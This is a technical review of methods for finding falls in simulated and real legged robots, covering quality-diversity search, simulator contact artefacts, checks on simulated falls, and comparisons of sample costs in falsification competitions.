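MAP-Elites changes stored solutions in random directions, which is slow when there are many numbers to set. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, reviews several faster versions. CMA-ME uses CMA-ES to propose candidates but ranks them by how much they improve the archive:

$$\Delta = J(x) - J_{\text{cell}},$$

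where $J_{\text{cell}}$ is the score already stored in the candidate's cell, or zero if the cell is empty. A mediocre fall in an empty cell can therefore rank above an excellent one in a cell that already holds a good solution.

This ranking stops working if every fall has the same score. Once the cells in a region hold falls that score 180, further falls there improve nothing, and the search has no direction to follow. CMA-MAE solves this by replacing $J_{\text{cell}}$ with a threshold $t$ that rises gradually:

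$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha J(x).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold that starts at zero, four consecutive falls in the same cell that each score 180 count as improvements of 180, 90, 45 and 22.5. Cells with few visits keep low thresholds, so the search moves towards them even when all falls score the same. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary CMA-ES, and setting it to 1 gives CMA-ME.

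CMA-MEGA adds gradients. It needs the derivatives of the score and of each descriptor $m_i$, and proposes

$$x' = x + c_0 \nabla J(x) + \sum_i c_i \nabla m_i(x).$$

CMA-ES then searches only over the coefficients $c$, which for version B with two descriptors are three numbers instead of 1,000. The descriptors must vary smoothly, so they can include the trunk's roll and pitch at the end of the rollout but not which body part lands first. All the problems of gradients through contact also apply to the descriptors.

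A surrogate model can reduce the number of rollouts. The model, a neural network, learns to predict the score and descriptors, and the search fills an archive using only those predictions. The program then runs a sample of the archive in the simulator, retrains the network on the results and repeats. Early predictions are poor, but the search still produces varied disturbances, which make good training data. Nikolaidis reports large improvements in quality and variety, mostly in video games and mazes.

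### Searches for varied failures on legged robots

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* describes the closest use on legged robots, though it searched for terrain instead of pushes. It ran CMA-MAE against a walking controller for a simulated Cassie. Each terrain was a mixture of eight bumps and hollows, specified by 64 numbers. Five descriptors measured the shares of the robot's penalties that came from forward-speed errors, sideways-speed errors, turning errors, hard foot contacts and stumbles. A sixth recorded whether the pelvis hit the ground.

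The team ran each terrain 20 times from slightly different starting states and favoured terrains that caused similar trouble every time. The search took 4 million rollouts, or about eight hours on two graphics cards, and stored 930 terrains. The pelvis hit the ground at least once on 598 of them, so about a third of the stored terrains caused no falls of this kind. The grid had 200,000 cells, but the five shares must add up to 1, so terrains could fill only about 3,500 of them. The search filled about 27% of those 3,500.

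One terrain in the archive showed that the robot always veered to the same side on a narrow platform of a particular width. Ordinary test terrains might never have revealed this weakness. Training on the archive also improved the controller. On archive terrains left out of training, it succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% after training on difficult random terrains. On new random terrains the difference was much smaller, 99.0% compared with 98.2%.

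The team did not test how many cells random search or ordinary CMA-ES would fill, so the study doesn't show how much the archive helped. They also note that some terrains may be impossible for the robot to cross. No published study appears to have built a similar archive of pushes for a legged robot.

Other recent work looked for varied falls without such an archive. Xu and colleagues trained a model to generate whole episodes of a simulated humanoid and used it to choose 50 starting poses to run. On average, 21.5 of these poses led to new falls, compared with 17.6 for the best rival method, though the difference could be due to chance. Random poses would have led to about three. When the falls were sorted into groups, those found with the model also covered more groups than those found by the other methods, for almost every number of groups used.

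Bartlett and colleagues added variety as a second goal and rewarded each new test for being far from earlier ones. They report up to 83% more distinct failures for a simulated car and 40% more for a parking task, but list no such gain for their humanoid. Rewarding different inputs may not be enough to find different falls, because two very different pushes can cause the same fall. On a real Unitree Go2, Parashar and colleagues found two mirror-image groups of failures that depended on the commanded sideways and turning speeds.

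### What the tester must specify in advance

| Approach | What the tester specifies | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | The number of searches and how their starting points vary | Failure modes that a single search rarely reaches |
| Changed rewards | A reward for each kind of failure | Kinds of failure the tester did not think of |
| Archives | Descriptors, their ranges, the cell size and a score | Differences that no descriptor records |
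| Sampling, as in RADIUM | A probability distribution over disturbances and a failure threshold | Failure modes that the distribution makes very unlikely |

These entries come mostly from reasoning about the methods, since nobody has compared all four on the same legged robot. Restarts require the fewest decisions and archives the most, so restarts are a sensible first step when each search takes little compute. According to *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), the main difficulty in using one version of MAP-Elites is choosing the success condition, score and descriptors, which requires expert knowledge.

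Adding many descriptors as a precaution soon becomes impractical because the number of cells grows so quickly. With ten intervals per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. Software can choose the descriptors automatically, but it may emphasize the wrong features. *AutoQD* (2025) describes a search for varied ways of walking that used automatically chosen descriptors. On one simulated two-legged robot, these descriptors gave too much weight to the feet, and the search missed gaits in which the legs lift fully.

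Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend starting with a few descriptors and adding more after studying the failures. Their own archive did not record whether one bottle stood behind the other, and they had to replay the stored runs to learn that this mattered. A tester who replays falls from version A and sees the robot's feet crossing could add the distance between the feet as a descriptor and run the search again.

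## Which falls are products of the simulator?

Before engineers repair a controller, they need to know which falls in an archive could happen to the real robot. Some are simulator artefacts, and a search finds more of these than random testing does because it selects disturbances by their simulated score. A push can score highly by knocking the robot off balance or by triggering an error in the simulated physics, and engineers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

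Suppose 1,000 pushes would tilt a real robot by 20 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The simulator adds an independent error to each tilt, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The worst simulated push will typically tilt the robot by about 43 degrees, which is 23 more than average. Simulator error causes half of the variance, so it also causes about half of that excess, and the same push would tilt the real robot by only about 31 degrees. For pushes picked at random, the errors would average out.

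### Feet that sink, hover and slide

Rigid contact follows a few rules. The ground can push a foot but not pull it, and only while the two are touching. Friction can't exceed a fixed multiple of the force that presses the foot down, and it opposes the motion of a sliding foot. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most common simulators relax at least one of these rules to make the computation easier.

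MuJoCo makes contact slightly soft, so a foot sinks into the ground before the simulator pushes it out. By default, this correction has a time constant $t_c$ of 20 milliseconds. If the contact acts like a spring with just enough damping to prevent a bounce, a foot that lands at speed $v$ sinks by up to

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,t_c}{e},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. At 1 m/s, that is about 7 mm.

Soft simulated contact can be realistic, depending on the robot's foot. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared simulators with 22 recorded jumps by a Cassie robot and 550 tosses of an acrylic cube. The contact settings that fit Cassie's landings were much softer than those that fit the cube's impacts, possibly because the robot has rubber pads and other flexible parts. The simulators reproduced most of the robot's motion in the 50 milliseconds around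 impact, but when Cassie landed on the rear of its feet, the simulated robot twisted more severely than the real one. The researchers suggest this happened because the simulators apply forces at single points, which can't resist twisting as a patch of rubber can. A push that makes a robot land on its heels might therefore cause a fall only in simulation.

Sliding feet cause a different error. In the contact model that MuJoCo and Drake use, a sliding foot hovers above the ground at a height of

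$$\Delta t\,\mu\,v_{\text{slide}},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction. With the running example's step of 0.005 seconds, a coefficient of 0.8 and a sliding speed of 0.5 m/s, the gap is 2 mm. MuJoCo also softens friction itself. When Le Lidec and colleagues pushed a simulated four-legged robot sideways as it stood on softened contacts, its feet oscillated where dry friction would have held them still. A search could exploit this by using small, well-timed forces to make the feet creep apart.

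The choice of contact model matters most when feet slip. The same team ran a walking controller with several contact models in one program, so that nothing else differed. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the speed differed significantly between models. A fall search tends to push the robot into slips and stumbles, where results from different simulators are least likely to match.

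### Solver errors that add energy

Many simulators, including PhysX and Bullet, calculate contact forces one contact at a time and repeat the process to make the forces consistent. They may stop after a fixed number of repetitions, before the forces are consistent, and the remaining error affects the robot's motion.

Errors in detecting contact can be more dramatic. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms that place objects in containers. In one trial, an arm put a can in a basket, and PhysX wrongly detected a deep overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall. PhysX removed the overlap in one 0.004-second step, which raised the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 m/s and threw it out of the basket. Across five container tasks, 40 of one controller's 44 failures included an error of this kind.

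Those figures don't apply to walking on flat ground, where feet don't meet thin walls, but a foot that catches on a thin stair edge might cause similar errors. Rewards like the one Shi and colleagues used, which rises with the square of the trunk's rolling speed, would strongly favour any disturbance that caused such a kick.

### Ideal motors and impossible pushes

Simulated motors often deliver the requested torque instantly and lack the internal inertia of real ones. *SKooP* (2026) notes that the simulator Isaac Gym sets the inertia of a motor's rotor to zero by default, and that this value caused failures in MuJoCo. Acosta and colleagues left Bullet out of their Cassie tests because it doesn't natively model this inertia, which strongly affects how the robot moves.

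A disturbance can also be impossible even when the simulated physics is correct. An adversary that reverses its force at every control step completes 25 cycles per second, which no person pushing a robot could do. The rate limit and smoothness penalty described earlier are meant to prevent this. Very fast forces act on about the same time scale as MuJoCo's soft contact, so their effect may depend on a setting the tester never measured.

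Whether a robot falls depends on how quickly a force builds up as well as on its size. *Standing Tall* (2025) reports that a standing controller for the Digit humanoid withstood simulated pushes of up to 207.4 N when they were abrupt, but only up to 28.8 N when they were gradual. A tester who limits only the size of a force could therefore exclude realistic shoves or allow unrealistic steady pressure.

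### A controller that exploited its simulator

The clearest recent example of this exploitation on a legged robot comes from a controller rather than an adversary. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the four-legged Unitree Go2, leaving out one part of their method at a time. One version had no limits on joint torque, speed or acceleration, on trunk tilt, or on how fast its commands could change. It learned to cross fairly difficult terrain by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator, using motions the real robot could not safely perform. It exceeded the limit it broke most often in 53.4% of control steps, compared with 0.5% for the full method.

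The team diagnosed the problem in simulation and did not run this version on the robot. The study also does not show how often an adversary would exploit the same errors. But the team trained the controller with PPO, the algorithm Shi and colleagues used for their adversary, and PPO increases reward in the same way whether the reward is for walking or for causing falls.

### Which searches are most exposed?

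No published experiment appears to have compared how often the four families find simulator artefacts on the same legged robot, so the following table is based on reasoning about the algorithms.

| Search | What increases its exposure | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning adversary | 500 decisions per rollout, each of which can respond to a foot strike; very many rollouts | Limits on how fast the force can change |
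| Gradients | Derivatives that follow the errors of softened contact | Softening only the gradient, not the rollout |
| CMA-ES or cross-entropy, 1,000 numbers | Many forces to adjust, though fixed in advance | Holding each force for longer |
| CMA-ES or cross-entropy, 4 numbers | Repeated selection of the highest scores | Only one push to adjust |
| Bayesian optimization, 4 numbers | Acting on a few unusually high scores | Few rollouts; a smooth model tends to miss narrow errors |

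An adversary that acts at every step has the most opportunities to trigger simulator artefacts. It can detect the sudden change in joint velocity when a foot lands, push at that moment, and do the same at the next footfall. Its large number of rollouts also makes it more likely to encounter a rare artefact. If random disturbances trigger a particular artefact once in 100,000 rollouts, a search with 200 random rollouts has a 0.2% chance of encountering it, while one with 410,000 has a 98% chance. Once the adversary has encountered the artefact, training makes the disturbance that caused it more likely.

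Gradient searches that soften contact in the rollout itself can find falls that wouldn't happen on a hard floor. Stiffer contact reduces this risk, but Paulus and colleagues point out that gradient errors grow with stiffness and impact speed.

Searching over only four numbers leaves less room to exploit narrow simulator errors, but it doesn't protect against broad ones. If the simulated floor is too slippery, every search will find falls that depend on the low friction. An archive that stores the gentlest push in each cell can also lose genuine falls, because an artefact that topples the robot with almost no force will replace them.

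### What Shi and colleagues confirmed on a real robot

Shi and colleagues tested one of their attacks on a real ANYmal running the controller from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The attack combined false walking commands with errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its orientation. Both are inputs to the controller's software, so the team could apply them to the real robot without reproducing a physical force.

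The attack destabilized the robot on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. The team stopped the real trial before the robot hit the floor to avoid damaging it. When they scaled the orientation errors down to at most 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings. The threshold for this attack therefore lay between 2 and 3 degrees in both, which is better evidence than a match at a single limit. However, the published results show only individual runs, so we can't tell from them how often the attack succeeds.

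The team did not replay any of the adversary's pushes on hardware because they could not reproduce them accurately. The test therefore doesn't validate the simulated falls caused by pushes on the trunk or forces on the feet. A simulator could predict the effect of a 3-degree sensor error well and still get the response to a 100 N push wrong, since the push may make the feet slide in ways the sensor error doesn't.

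After retraining the controller, the team attacked the real robot again with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees while an operator pushed it by hand, and it stayed up. This is evidence that the retraining helped, but the operator chose the pushes, so the test doesn't show whether the pushes found in simulation would have made the real robot fall.

### Checking a fall in simulation

A tester should first confirm that an unchanged replay reproduces the fall, because otherwise a later difference could come from the replay itself. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX can't exactly restore a saved state once objects touch, so they always replayed trials from the start.

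The replay also allows a check for energy that appears from nowhere. Let $E_t$ be the robot's kinetic plus potential energy at physics step $t$. Ground that doesn't move can take energy from the robot but can't add any, so

$$E_{t+1} - E_t \;\le\; \Big(\sum_j \tau_j \dot q_j + x_t \cdot v_t\Big)\Delta t + \varepsilon.$$

The sum is the power of the joint motors, $x_t \cdot v_t$ is the power of the push, and $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding and for energy that soft contact stores and returns. A large violation just before the fall is a reason to check for an artefact, but not proof of one. Zhou and colleagues used an automatic detector based on sudden changes in speed, and on two of their benchmarks fewer than a third of the trials it flagged contained a real artefact.

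One check is to halve the time step, so that the running example uses eight physics steps per control decision instead of four, with the controller and the push unchanged. If the fall disappears, it may have depended on the coarse time step. If it remains, the contact model could still be wrong, because a smaller step only makes the solution to the same equations more accurate. Acosta and colleagues found that steps shorter than about 0.0007 seconds did not improve any simulator's predictions of real cube tosses. Some simulators also strengthen contact corrections as the step shrinks, so halving it changes two things at once.

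The tester can check whether a fall depends on the simulator's contact settings by changing friction, stiffness, damping and the number of solver iterations one at a time. For the Cassie robot, a wide range of stiffness and damping values fitted the recorded landings about equally well, so a fall that occurs with only one of these values is doubtful. But a fall that needs low friction still matters if the robot may have to walk on wet floors.

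A fall that persists through this check may still be a product of the simulator if the tester changed the wrong setting. When Zhou and colleagues increased the number of solver iterations in PhysX, the can still flew out in 90% of starting positions, and it moved faster. Limiting how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects slowed the can. But leaving that limit on for whole trials reduced success on another task from 90% to 50%, so the team usually switched it on just before the error and off shortly afterwards.

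Replaying a fall in a second simulator can help show whether the first one produced it, and the test is most informative when the two use different contact models. MuJoCo and Drake relax the same rule for sliding feet, so both may produce the same false slip, while PhysX uses another method. The robot model must also match. Acosta and colleagues had to represent some of Cassie's leg linkages differently in Drake and MuJoCo, and such a difference could change the outcome of a push for reasons unrelated to contact.

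To recheck a fall caused by a state-feedback adversary, the tester can either replay the recorded forces or let the adversary react again. If the robot's steps shift slightly, the recorded forces soon arrive at the wrong points in its stride, so a real weakness may seem to disappear. An adversary that reacts can adjust its timing, but it may then cause a different fall.

A tester can check a simulated fall by rerunning the simulation with slight changes to the disturbance. For a push in version A, the tester might run 100 copies, varying the force by 1%, the direction by a degree and the start time by a few milliseconds. If the robot falls in only two of them, the fall may depend on a numerical accident, or it may be a real fall near the limit of what the robot can withstand. The impacts on Digit were near that limit, where a difference of 0.002 m/s separated recovery from falling. This check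 will not catch falls caused by a broad error, such as the wrong friction.

The copies may fall in different ways even if they share a cause. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes falls as highly chaotic and warns that similar-looking falls can have very different recorded motions. Testers should therefore compare how the robot lost its balance rather than how it moved afterward.

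Rejecting every fall that fails any of these four checks would discard many real falls. If each check wrongly rejected 10% of real falls, independently of the others, 34% of real falls would fail at least one. It is safer to use the results to decide which falls to test first on hardware, and to keep the rest on record.

### Evidence from replays across simulators

No published study appears to have searched for a legged robot's falls in one simulator and then replayed them in another. The closest work tests a controller in a new simulator with a fixed set of pushes. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* describes moving a humanoid controller from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo and applying forces of up to 500 N from four directions. At 200 N, the robot recovered in more than half of the trials in which it started out standing or squatting.

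*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) reran 236 simulated driving scenarios in which a pedestrian detection system had behaved unsafely, and 24 of them were no longer dangerous in the second simulator. The pedestrian's distance from the car often changed between simulators. This rate of about 10% is weak evidence about falls, which depend far more on contact.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a true defect if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This rule may be unreliable for robots that make contact, since Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet all predicted several of the same cube tosses poorly. Many of these tosses involved a corner or an edge striking the table with friction.

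Replaying every failure can be slow, so *SimFusion* (2026) uses a model to predict when a fast simulator for driving will agree with a more detailed one. The training data came from 592 scenarios, each run in both simulators. A similar model for legged robots could predict which kinds of push need replaying in a more detailed simulator, but training it would require a large set of replayed falls.

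### Testing the remaining falls on hardware

A hardware test avoids simulator errors but introduces other differences from the simulated test. In *Standing Tall*, the simulated pushes struck the centre of Digit's back. On the real robot, the researchers avoided that spot because it holds the onboard computer, and they pushed gradually with a pole. A slack cable secured the robot, and the motors switched off when the system detected a fall. If a robot stays up in such a test, the simulated fall may have been a simulator error, or the real push may have differed too much from the simulated one.

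A few trials also leave a lot of doubt. If the robot survives a push all ten times, its true chance of falling could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To avoid rejecting a real fall, the tester should measure the force that actually reached the robot and rerun the simulation with that force. Adjusting the simulator until it produces the observed fall is riskier, because many unrealistic settings can also make a robot fall.

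### Falls that the simulator hides

All of these checks start with a fall that the search has found, so they can't reveal real falls that never occur in simulation. Ideal motors are a likely cause, because they let a simulated robot catch itself faster than a real one could. Kordos and colleagues saw how misleading this can be when they compared their full method with a version trained without a penalty for energy use. That version handled harder terrain in simulation, but on the real robot it failed all five attempts at a course with two platforms and a ramp, while the full method succeeded in four of five.

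The team suspected timing errors, since the weaker controller spent about a quarter of its time with no feet on the ground. In simulation, they added a 20-millisecond delay (one control step). The weaker controller's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the full method's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s. A tester can run the whole fall search with such a delay to look for falls that perfect timing would prevent.

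Simulators that learn physics from recordings can miss almost all falls. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural networks trained on 10,000 recorded moments of an ANYmal walking, none of which was a fall. Controllers trained in some of these networks fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics simulator, but the networks predicted falls in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. Similarly, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a learned model that predicted stable walking for a controller that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator. A fall search in such a model could find nothing, however many rollouts it used, so the tester should first check that the model reproduces some known falls.

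## Can the methods' sample costs be compared fairly?

A good search method should find credible falls without needing too much simulation, but published studies measure the amount of simulation in units that don't convert easily. Uesato and colleagues counted episodes, Azakami and colleagues counted generations, and Shi and colleagues counted training iterations. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* gave each method a time budget in minutes, while Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, counted sampled tests. One generation of the search for torque errors on Ant took 12,000 rollouts, while one training iteration with Long and colleagues' batch size equals about 820. The number of rollouts in a minute can vary widely depending on the computer.

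### A common account of cost

The simulated control step is the best unit for comparing sample use across methods, because rollouts that end in a fall are short. The adversary that Shi and colleagues matched against human volunteers toppled the robot after 1.38 seconds on average, or 69 steps at 50 per second. Seven such rollouts use fewer steps than one that runs for the full 500. Counting rollouts therefore overstates how much simulation an adversary uses once it has learned to cause falls.

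Steps alone don't determine how long the tester waits. If a search needs $D$ batches of rollouts one after another, and each batch takes time $t_{\text{batch}}$, the total time is

$$T = D\,t_{\text{batch}} + T_{\text{alg}},$$

where $T_{\text{alg}}$ covers everything outside the simulator, such as fitting a model or updating a network. If a batch takes the same time however full it is, a Bayesian search that runs 200 pushes one at a time takes 13 times as long as 58,000 random pushes, which fit into 15 batches of 4,096. For gradients, the backward pass belongs in $t_{\text{batch}}$.

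Comparisons of sample counts can easily leave out tuning. Shi and colleagues trained adversaries with five different rewards, and the best adversary settled after 240 iterations. A tester who had to try all five rewards to find it would have used 2,210 iterations, about nine times as many.

Some methods also depend on data that someone else has already collected. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor uses records from the controller's training. The company that trained the controller needed no extra samples to get these records, but an outside laboratory without access to them would have to produce its own.

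The last item is reuse. If engineers test $V$ successive versions of a controller, the total number of rollouts is

$$N = N_{\text{tune}} + N_{\text{first}} + (V-1)\,N_{\text{again}}.$$

If a tester trains a new reinforcement-learning adversary for each of 20 versions and discards four more while tuning, the 24 adversaries require about 9.8 million rollouts, at 410,000 each.

The table lists the reported costs and converts them to rollouts where possible.

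| Study and search | System and disturbance | Goal | Cost as reported | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, failure predictor | Simulated standing humanoid, starting pose | First failure | 33 episodes (median) | 33, plus 200,000 training records |
| Shi and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Simulated ANYmal, disturbance chosen at every step | A fall | 240–720 iterations | 197,000–590,000, if batches matched Long and colleagues' |
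| Long and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Simulated four-legged robot, pushes | Test of a finished controller | 500 epochs | 410,000, if an epoch is one batch |
| *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, differential evolution | Simulated Ant, torque errors | Lowest walking reward | 1,250 minutes | 12,000 per generation |
| Azakami and colleagues, differential evolution | Simulated Humanoid, body shape | Lowest walking reward | 100 generations | 190,000 |
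| *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, CMA-MAE | Simulated Cassie, terrain | Many kinds of failure | 4 million rollouts, 8 hours on two graphics cards | 4 million |
| Parashar and colleagues, Gaussian-process search | Real Unitree Go2, walking commands | Many failures | 30 trials | 30 on hardware |
| Capito and colleagues, importance sampling | Simulated Rabbit, repeated pushes | Fall rate | 10,939 tests | 10,939 |

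The figures range from 30 to 4 million, but no two rows match on system, disturbance and goal. The shortest searches had the easiest tasks or the most help. The Go2 search counted failures other than falls, and the humanoid's predictor learned from earlier failures. Simulator gradients have no row because no fall search using them has been published.

### Direct comparisons on robots

*Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* is still the closest thing to a direct comparison on legged robots. Differential evolution beat finite differences and random search on Ant, and tied with random search on Humanoid. All the methods had equal computing time, which is fair when they run on the same machine, and this showed how much computation finite differences needs. Each gradient step took 900 rollouts on Ant (nine evaluations of 100 rollouts) and 1,800 on Humanoid.

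This result is weak evidence about differentiable simulators, where gradients could easily outrank evolution. A simulator gradient would replace the nine evaluations with one rollout and a backward pass, so averaging 100 gradients would take 100 such rollouts rather than 900. Computing the gradient this way would also avoid subtracting two noisy rewards.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues attacked ANYmal's sensor readings with both a learned adversary and gradient-based methods, which provides a second partial comparison. The difference in falls was too small to support a conclusion, and the gradient-based methods did not differentiate through the physics.

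*Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems* (2026) compared evolutionary and Bayesian search on robot problems outside fall testing. It used four simulated landscapes, where a longer evaluation gave a less noisy score. The study introduced a version of CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, that evaluates candidates for longer when their ranking is hard to predict. This version was more efficient and reliable than Bayesian optimization on the complex landscapes. On the simpler ones, Bayesian optimization was more efficient and the two were equally reliable.

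The adaptive version also converged 24–65% faster than ordinary CMA-ES, even when ordinary CMA-ES used the best fixed evaluation time for each landscape. In a fall search, the equivalent of evaluation time is the number of rollouts per disturbance. The study of joint attacks used 100 rollouts for every method, which keeps the scores equally accurate but may disadvantage methods that could work with five.

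### What the falsification competitions measure

Engineers who test control software have held a yearly contest for this kind of search since 2017. In the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, each entry looks for inputs that make a simulated system break a stated requirement. The systems, none of which have legs, include a car's automatic transmission, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance and a steam condenser. Each entry gets ten runs per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per run. A graded score called robustness is used in place of the fall score, and it turns negative when the system breaks the requirement.

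One requirement in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) is that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Ten numbers describe each attempt, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Full throttle at only the first three throttle points gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of 0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 and a score of −0.21, which violates the requirement.

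They list the best entry from 2025 beside uniform random sampling on 21 requirements. Random sampling succeeded in all ten runs on 12 requirements and in none on six. FReaK was the best tool on 20 of the 21. It fits an approximate linear model to the simulations and calculates promising inputs from that model, so it belongs to none of the four families compared here. Neither the Bayesian entry nor one based on simulated annealing was the best on any requirement.

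On the remaining requirement, random sampling needed 28.5 simulations on average and the best competition tool needed 31.4. With ten runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a result this close shows why every comparison needs a random baseline. Ten runs are also too few to establish reliability, because a tool that succeeds in all ten could still fail in one run out of four in the long run, at 95% confidence.

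*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) remarks that the entries work so differently that it is hard to choose a measure. The contestants settled on the share of runs that succeed and the mean number of simulations in those runs. The second figure leaves out every simulation spent on runs that found nothing. If $k$ of $n$ runs succeed with a mean of $\bar S$, and the others use their whole budget $B$, the number of simulations per failure found is

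$$\frac{k\bar S + (n-k)B}{k}.$$

| Requirement | Search | Successful runs | Mean when successful | Simulations per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in first gear | Random | 1 of 10 | 923 | 14,423 |
| Time in fourth gear | Random | 3 of 10 | 932 | 4,432 |
| Gap between two cars | FReaK | 10 of 10 | 176.7 | 176.7 |
| Gap between two cars | Language model | 5 of 10 | 58.6 | 158.6 |

The first two rows have nearly the same mean, although one search used more than three times as many simulations as the other. In the last row, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to propose the inputs, and limited it to 100 simulations per run to save money. Their method ranks below FReaK in the contest because half of its runs failed, but a tester who restarted it after each failed run would expect to use slightly fewer simulations than with FReaK.

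Different simulation budgets also distort success rates. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a new reinforcement-learning entry, CRLFal, with a limit of 100 simulations, while two competing entries had limits of 1,500. If one random input in 1,000 caused a failure, random sampling would find a failure in 10% of runs with the smaller limit and 78% with the larger one.

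CRLFal's small simulation limit also shows how much the number of simulations reinforcement learning needs depends on the problem. CRLFal's algorithm stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, whereas PPO discards them. It also makes few decisions per simulation. On the five-car problem, it sets the input once every five seconds, so 100 simulations contain 2,000 decisions, as many as four rollouts of version B.

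### Knowledge that simulation counts leave out

The language model broke six of the 21 requirements on its first simulation in every run. A numerical search starts with no information, but the language model's prompt included names such as "throttle" and "speed" and the requirement it had to break. It never broke four of the other requirements.

People can supply the same kind of help. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind ATheNA, the simulated-annealing entry, studied each model and wrote a scoring function for it by hand. For the first-gear requirement, the function rewarded throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three points, and the automatic score had no weight. The engineers had already done much of the searching, and the number of simulations does not include that work.

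The choice of problems also affects the comparison. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) left out competition problems on which random search succeeded more than half the time within 75 simulations. This makes differences between good methods easier to see, but it also means the results can't show how often a tester needs a good method.

The competition's lessons about counting samples apply directly to legged robots, but its rankings of the tools probably don't carry over. Most of its problems have few inputs, and a car's speed changes gradually as the throttle opens. A linear model that works well there may predict a slipping foot poorly. The contestants also run their tools on their own computers, so the organizers don't compare running times, and readers can't tell from the results how much a method gains from simulating thousands of robots at once.

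### Comparisons in driving tests

Driving research includes at least one direct comparison between two of the four families. Weng and colleagues cite AV-FUZZER, an evolutionary search that caused a collision in fewer simulated runs than adaptive stress testing, a method based on reinforcement learning. The car ran the self-driving program Apollo, so the result might not hold for other programs.

Their own driving tests show that a method that causes far more failures can still miss some that another method finds. They simulated a car following another vehicle and tried five ways of controlling the vehicle in front. A neural network trained with an evolution strategy caused a collision in 41% of 1,000 runs against one driving program, compared with 16% for a set of rules based on official test procedures. Yet about 7% of starting conditions counted as safe against the network but not against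 the rules. In one of them, the vehicle controlled by the network changed lanes and braked too early, which gave the car behind time to stop. Under the rules, the vehicle in front waited longer and caused a crash.

### An impossibility theorem for safety tests

Weng and colleagues argue that the trouble goes deeper than inconsistent units. They adapted the "no free lunch" theorem from optimization to safety testing. Take two searches that cover the same disturbances and differ only in the order in which they try them. Let $F$ be the set of all possible systems, meaning every conceivable robot and controller, and let $g_m$ be a particular sequence of results from $m$ rollouts. The theorem states that

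$$\sum_{f \in F} P(g_m \mid f, m, \text{search 1}) = \sum_{f \in F} P(g_m \mid f, m, \text{search 2}).$$

Averaged over all systems, the two searches are equally likely to produce any given result, including an early fall. This also holds for searches that choose each disturbance based on earlier results, as long as they never repeat a test.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are four possible pushes, and each either topples the robot or doesn't, so there are 16 possible robots. If all are equally likely, whichever push the tester tries first topples 8 of them. If the robot stays up, 8 candidates remain, and each of the three untried pushes topples 4. The first result doesn't help the tester choose the next push, so the best search does no better than trying the pushes in random order.

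The theorem does not cover adversaries with different feedback rules, because they apply different disturbances. So it can't be used to determine whether a state-feedback adversary beats a search over forces fixed in advance.

Its proof also treats all combinations of rollout outcomes as equally likely. Ignorance about the robot does not justify this assumption when the same unknown physics applies at every step. For example, a robot might receive two pushes in a row, each from the left or the right, and return to the same posture if it survives the first. Four kinds of robot are possible: one falls to a push from either side, one only to a push from the left, one only to a push from the right, and one to neither. Two pushes from the left topple two of the four kinds, while one push from each side topples three. So even a tester who knows nothing else about the robot should vary the pushes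 within a rollout.

### What the Cassie tests add

Weng and colleagues tested two controllers on a simulated Cassie with the same range of forces. One was a neural network with memory, trained by reinforcement learning, and the other came from an evolution strategy. The first was weaker against pushes from behind and to the left, especially when it walked slowly or backwards. A search would have found the second controller's falls faster by starting with pushes that drove the robot backwards. An order of testing that found falls quickly on one controller would therefore have wasted rollouts on the other.

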